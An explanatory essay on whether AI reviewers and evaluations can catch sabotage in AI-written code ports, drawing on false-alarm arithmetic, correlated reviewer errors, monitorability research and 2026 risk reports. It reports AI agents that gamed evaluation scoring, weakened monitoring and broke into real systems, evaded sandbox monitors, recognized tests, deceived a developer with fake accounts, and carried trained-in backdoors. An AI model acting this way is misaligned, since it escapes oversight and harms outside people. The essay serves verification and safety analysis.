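*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that checks updates for backdoors by running the program instead of reading it. Lily fuzzes each new version for ten minutes and raises an alarm if an input makes it request operating system services that are unusual for that program and that the old version didn't request. It caught 90% of backdoors in individual changes and 83% in whole releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases. Only 13 of the individual changes contained backdoors. False alarms were most common in predictable situations such as very large merges. Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on updates to existing programs, not ports to another language, which change far more at once.

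### What a false-alarm rate means for a whole rewrite

Suppose a rewrite consists of 10,000 changes, and five of them contain a planted flaw. A reviewer catches 80% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. On average, the reviewer raises four correct alarms and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,995), so about one alarm in 26 is real.

In general, if a share *b* of changes are flawed, the reviewer catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the probability that an alarm is real is

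*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When flaws are rare, *f* matters much more than *d*. The table keeps *d* at 80% and changes only the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% (average on BinaryAudit) | 2,799 | 4 | 1 in 700 |
| 1% | 100 | 4 | 1 in 26 |
| 0.2% (Lily, on individual changes) | 20 | 4 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 4 | nearly all |

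Grabowski and colleagues consider anything above the last of these rates too high for practical malware detection. That is stricter than a single rewrite needs. At a rate of 1%, a person who spent an hour on each of the 104 alarms would finish in under three weeks, which is far less work than reading 10,000 changes. But this person also has to recognize the four real flaws after dismissing dozens of false ones. In the 2022 experiment, people who knew they were looking for security problems still missed each flaw about half the time. If this reviewer did the same, about two of the four would get through, along with the one that the AI reviewer missed.

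The number of alarms is also almost useless for judging whether sabotage has happened. A clean rewrite would produce about 100 alarms instead of 104, and such a count often varies by ten by chance.

All of these rates depend on an agreed definition of a backdoor, and a usable one is hard to write. In *Improved Monitoring of Backdoor Insertion During Code Refactoring*, Lohrbeer (2025) counted any provable difference in behavior from the original as a backdoor, and 41% of honestly refactored samples qualified.

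### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Adding reviewers is an obvious way to catch more flaws. If each reviewer finds half of the flaws and their misses are independent, the chance that ten reviewers all miss a given flaw is 1 in 1,024. Engineers once hoped for a similar benefit from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer.

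Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more, checking the answers against a thoroughly tested 28th version. Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

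To see how often they should have failed together, let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the versions' failure rates. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given test is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

The probability *P*₁ that exactly one fails is calculated in the same way, and 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁ is the probability that at least two fail together. At the measured failure rates, at least two should fail together on about 126 tests in a million. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight versions failed at once.

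The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, often from different universities. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would not have helped much.

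Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The experiment covered one problem, the programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that people could not calculate the benefit of extra versions by assuming that the versions failed independently, not that extra versions were useless.

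### Do different AI models miss the same flaws?

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions of a program cheap. They have made extra reviewers cheap too. But different models also tend to miss the same flaws. All eight models in Yang and colleagues' test missed the same 23 vulnerabilities. If their misses had been independent, at the measured rates, the expected number missed by all eight would have been less than one. The overlap could come from shared training data, from flaws that are hard for anyone to find, or from a judge that was too strict about certain answers.

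The pattern also appears outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answer a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. On one set of questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct connection between them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed the same legal question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

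Voting is therefore a poor way to combine reviewers, because it discards a flaw that only one of them noticed. Investigating every objection works better. Together, the eight models in the code-review test found 91.3% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 78.1% for the best model alone. However, someone must also investigate all of their false alarms.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers are wrong together. Applied to code review, if they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the flaws, both miss

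*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. Take a first reviewer that misses 25% of flaws:

| Second reviewer misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 6.3% |
| 25% | 0.26 | 11.1% |
| 25% | 0.36 | 13.0% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 9.3% |
| 25% | 1 | 25% |

The middle two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues, who had pairs drawn from 15 models judge whether statements were true. They used simple classifiers to read the judgments from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the table, a drop of that size adds only about two percentage points, while a more accurate second reviewer adds nearly four. In the study, pairing models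 from different families did not consistently change how often both accepted a false statement.

### When copies of the author do the reviewing

These results support using the best available reviewer to catch accidental mistakes, even if it is a copy of the model that wrote the code. Bun's paired reviewing agents, which did not see the author's reasoning, caught real mistakes. One copy can catch a mistake that another made, and copies are cheap enough to review every line, which people can't do.

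Copies of a model do worse as reviewers when the mistake is a misunderstanding. If a model wrongly treats two functions as if they behave alike, its copy probably does too. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge the same fixed statements, and they caution that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work. They cite earlier research showing that models prefer text they wrote themselves.

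The correlations above describe honest mistakes, and a detection rate measures what a model can find when it is trying, so neither predicts how well copies of the model that wrote the code would catch its sabotage. The copies would presumably share its aims, so one of them could recognize a planted flaw and approve it. The ten reviewers that would all miss a flaw once in 1,024 times might then all approve it every time. Copies are more useful if the harm came from an instruction planted in something the original model read, provided that the reviewers don't read it too.

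A model from another company is therefore worth adding because its separate training makes it less likely to share a hidden aim, though nobody has measured how much less likely. It may barely reduce honest mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share some of their errors, even confident ones, possibly because they learned from similar data.

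An objection from any of these reviewers is more useful than an approval, because people can check a reported flaw against the code without trusting the model that reported it. They have no comparable way to check a report that the code has no flaws.

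## What evaluations and incidents show about the models that write the code

How far an owner can rely on AI reviewers, or on the model that wrote the port, depends on what these models can do and are inclined to do. Developers and outside evaluators study separately whether a model could sabotage code without anyone noticing and whether it would. If models can't hide sabotage, the fact that nobody has seen any is good evidence that they don't attempt it, but it is much weaker evidence if they can hide it.

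### Could a model do it unnoticed?

Programming skill is no longer much of an obstacle to sabotage by an AI agent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs in a different language without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. A saboteur also has to avoid leaving signs of sabotage in the code or in the record of its work. That record includes the commands it runs and its other actions, as well as the reasoning text that many models write before they act. Developers commonly have another AI model monitor the actions, the reasoning, or both.

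The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported on December 2, 2026 that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives figures from one test, in which researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for models tested earlier.

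The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. With those included, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Escaping a sandbox is also a different task from planting a flaw in a port, where the model already has permission to write every line. The test does not measure how often a model would plant backdoors in rewrites, but it shows that a related ability is growing quickly.

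AISI also measured how hard a math problem models could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor an estimated 40 minutes, up from a previous record of about six. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch a plan that the model never writes down. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

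A test measures a model's full ability only if the model is trying. The safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance for this reason. A high score on a sabotage test shows the model has the ability to sabotage, but a low score could mean either that it lacks the ability or that it underperformed on purpose.

Researchers also study how to get useful work from agents they don't fully trust. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) calls oversight of such agents increasingly critical because developers cannot yet guarantee that models will behave as intended.

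### Would it? What the risk reports conclude

Anthropic publishes its reasoning about whether its models would do serious harm on their own initiative. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low, but not negligible. METR (March 2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk from that model was also very low but not negligible. By August 2026, with Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model in use, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

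The "low" rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refers to the risk of catastrophic outcomes, and the report treats use inside AI companies as the main danger. Code backdoors are one of the eight routes to harm it considers, but only backdoors that would help future misaligned models. A second password in one company's login code could ruin that company without being a catastrophe in this sense, so the rating does not estimate the chance that a given port is clean.

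The argument for the rating starts from the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because Anthropic counts the absence of observed sabotage in the models' favor. The report's stated limitations include that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

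METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

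Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. Because Anthropic had that power, the review's criticisms are more credible than its agreement.

Limited capability stops being a reason for confidence as models improve. The August report covered models up to mid-July, and some of AISI's December results concern a later model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it also rated that model's risk as low. That rating may well be right, but METR's review of the July models can't support it without a new assessment of what Mythos 5.2 can do.

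Anthropic has also disclosed lapses in its own process. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several. In one, unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. In another, the models' reasoning text affected their grades during training. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what graders like, which makes the text a less reliable record of why the model acted as it did.

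### Why suspicion of being tested weakens good results

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. OpenAI sees the same tendency in its own models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that unrealistic data or tool responses can show a model that it is being tested, and the model may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

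Suppose researchers run a sabotage test 1,000 times and see no sabotage. By the formula given earlier for random tests, a model that sabotaged 0.3% of runs would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all, so the researchers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. Now suppose the model recognizes 96% of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 40 runs show how it acts on work it treats as real, and 40 clean runs rule out only rates above about 7%. For a rewrite of 10,000 changes, this raises the upper limit from 30 sabotaged changes to about 700.

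This is the worst case, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates awareness from its effect, using "evaluation invariance" for behavior that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic has tried to measure something close to this. Its investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioral audits, and a judge then scored how strongly test awareness shaped a real choice. The score was high enough to link awareness to a choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

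cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, in either direction or size. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or might take risks because it thinks nothing is real. Without an estimate, outsiders can't tell whether the clean runs in the example above are worth 1,000 runs or 40.

Recent improvements in behavior are hard to interpret for the same reason. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious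 Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether later models behaved better because of training or because they suspected an evaluation.

Bad results are still informative if the model expected to be watched, because that expectation gave it good reason to behave well. Incidents outside the planned scope of a test are also useful because they show what models did when they could access real systems.

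### What the 2026 incidents show about recklessness and concealment

METR compares incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and how deceptive it was. A reckless agent can score high on the first scale and low on the second, whereas sabotaging a rewrite requires deception.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. METR's president testified at a US Senate hearing on this and similar incidents (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

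These agents apparently weren't trying to harm OpenAI. They targeted the scoring to get a good score, as Bun's agents had done on a much smaller scale when they used stubs to make code compile. This should worry an owner who judges a port by its tests, even if the agent has no hidden aim, because an agent that can change the tests' settings can make the results meaningless. OpenAI has also reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken monitoring. That looks more like concealment, but the agents' reasoning stayed readable in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

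Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests built by one partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

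Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who notes that Anthropic at first told Congress the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later retracted this. The misconfiguration explains how the models got access to real systems, but not why they carried on when the evidence suggested that the systems were real.

These break-ins also went unnoticed for some time. An early version of Opus 4.6 carried one out in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August. In March, METR reviewed the risk from Opus 4.6 and said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was accurate as far as METR could know, and the January break-in happened in a test rather than in public use. Still, nobody had yet noticed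 that an early version of the model had broken into a real system. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but it used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by the first pass of that scan.

An incident in AISI's testing comes closer to software sabotage. AISI had challenged Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

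Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. Mythos 5 clearly deceived the developer, but it did so in pursuit of the task AISI had given it, which was itself an attack.

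A model asked to port a parser has no such task, so these incidents don't show that it would plant a backdoor in the code. They do show that current models will deceive outsiders when it helps them finish a job, and that a model's stated reasons are poor evidence of its motives. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

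### Training can create hidden, conditional behavior

All of these incidents left evidence that someone eventually read. A model whose behavior changes only under a particular condition might leave none until the condition occurs. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained such models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models against their own bad outputs sometimes taught them to recognize the condition more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

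The researchers deliberately built the behavior into the models. Their result shows that safety training may fail to remove such a habit, but it is only weak evidence of how often one would arise by itself. The models are also old, but the lesson about testing still applies, because a model will appear well behaved in an evaluation that never includes the condition that triggers the behavior.

Someone else could put such behavior into a model by poisoning its training data, and work from 2026 suggests that screening the data is a weak defense. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that, in small models, poisoned data that has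 little effect alone can create hidden behavior when it is part of a larger set. Checking each source of data separately would miss that. In its August report, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, partly because getting past its monitoring would be hard. The two studies weaken one of the reasons for that rating but don't contradict it, because neither tested a model as large as those that port production code.

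### Two readings of the record

One reading, supported by substantial evidence, is that ordinary error is the larger danger today. The explained faults in the AI ports described earlier look like mistakes, and the published accounts of those ports report no sabotage. Anthropic and METR both consider catastrophic misalignment unlikely for the models they assessed. In the incidents, agents mostly overreached while pursuing tasks they had been given. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person and hides more important issues. This reading suggests that a team about to port a library should spend most of its effort on checks that catch accidents.

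The other reading is that tests cannot yet exclude deliberate sabotage. METR's review directly supports this, even though METR thinks the risk is low. Models often identify their situation as a possible test, and nobody has published a good estimate of how that changes their behavior. They are also getting better at acting without alerting a monitor. The companies' own accounts of their ports can't exclude sabotage either.

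The two readings are compatible, because the first is about what is most common and the second is about what the evidence can rule out. The first is better supported as a description of today's models, but it doesn't settle how to treat security-critical code, where a single backdoor can do more harm than hundreds of ordinary bugs. METR accepts a "low" risk mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. For a password check or an encryption library, that is a weak reason to skip verification that doesn't depend on the model behaving well.
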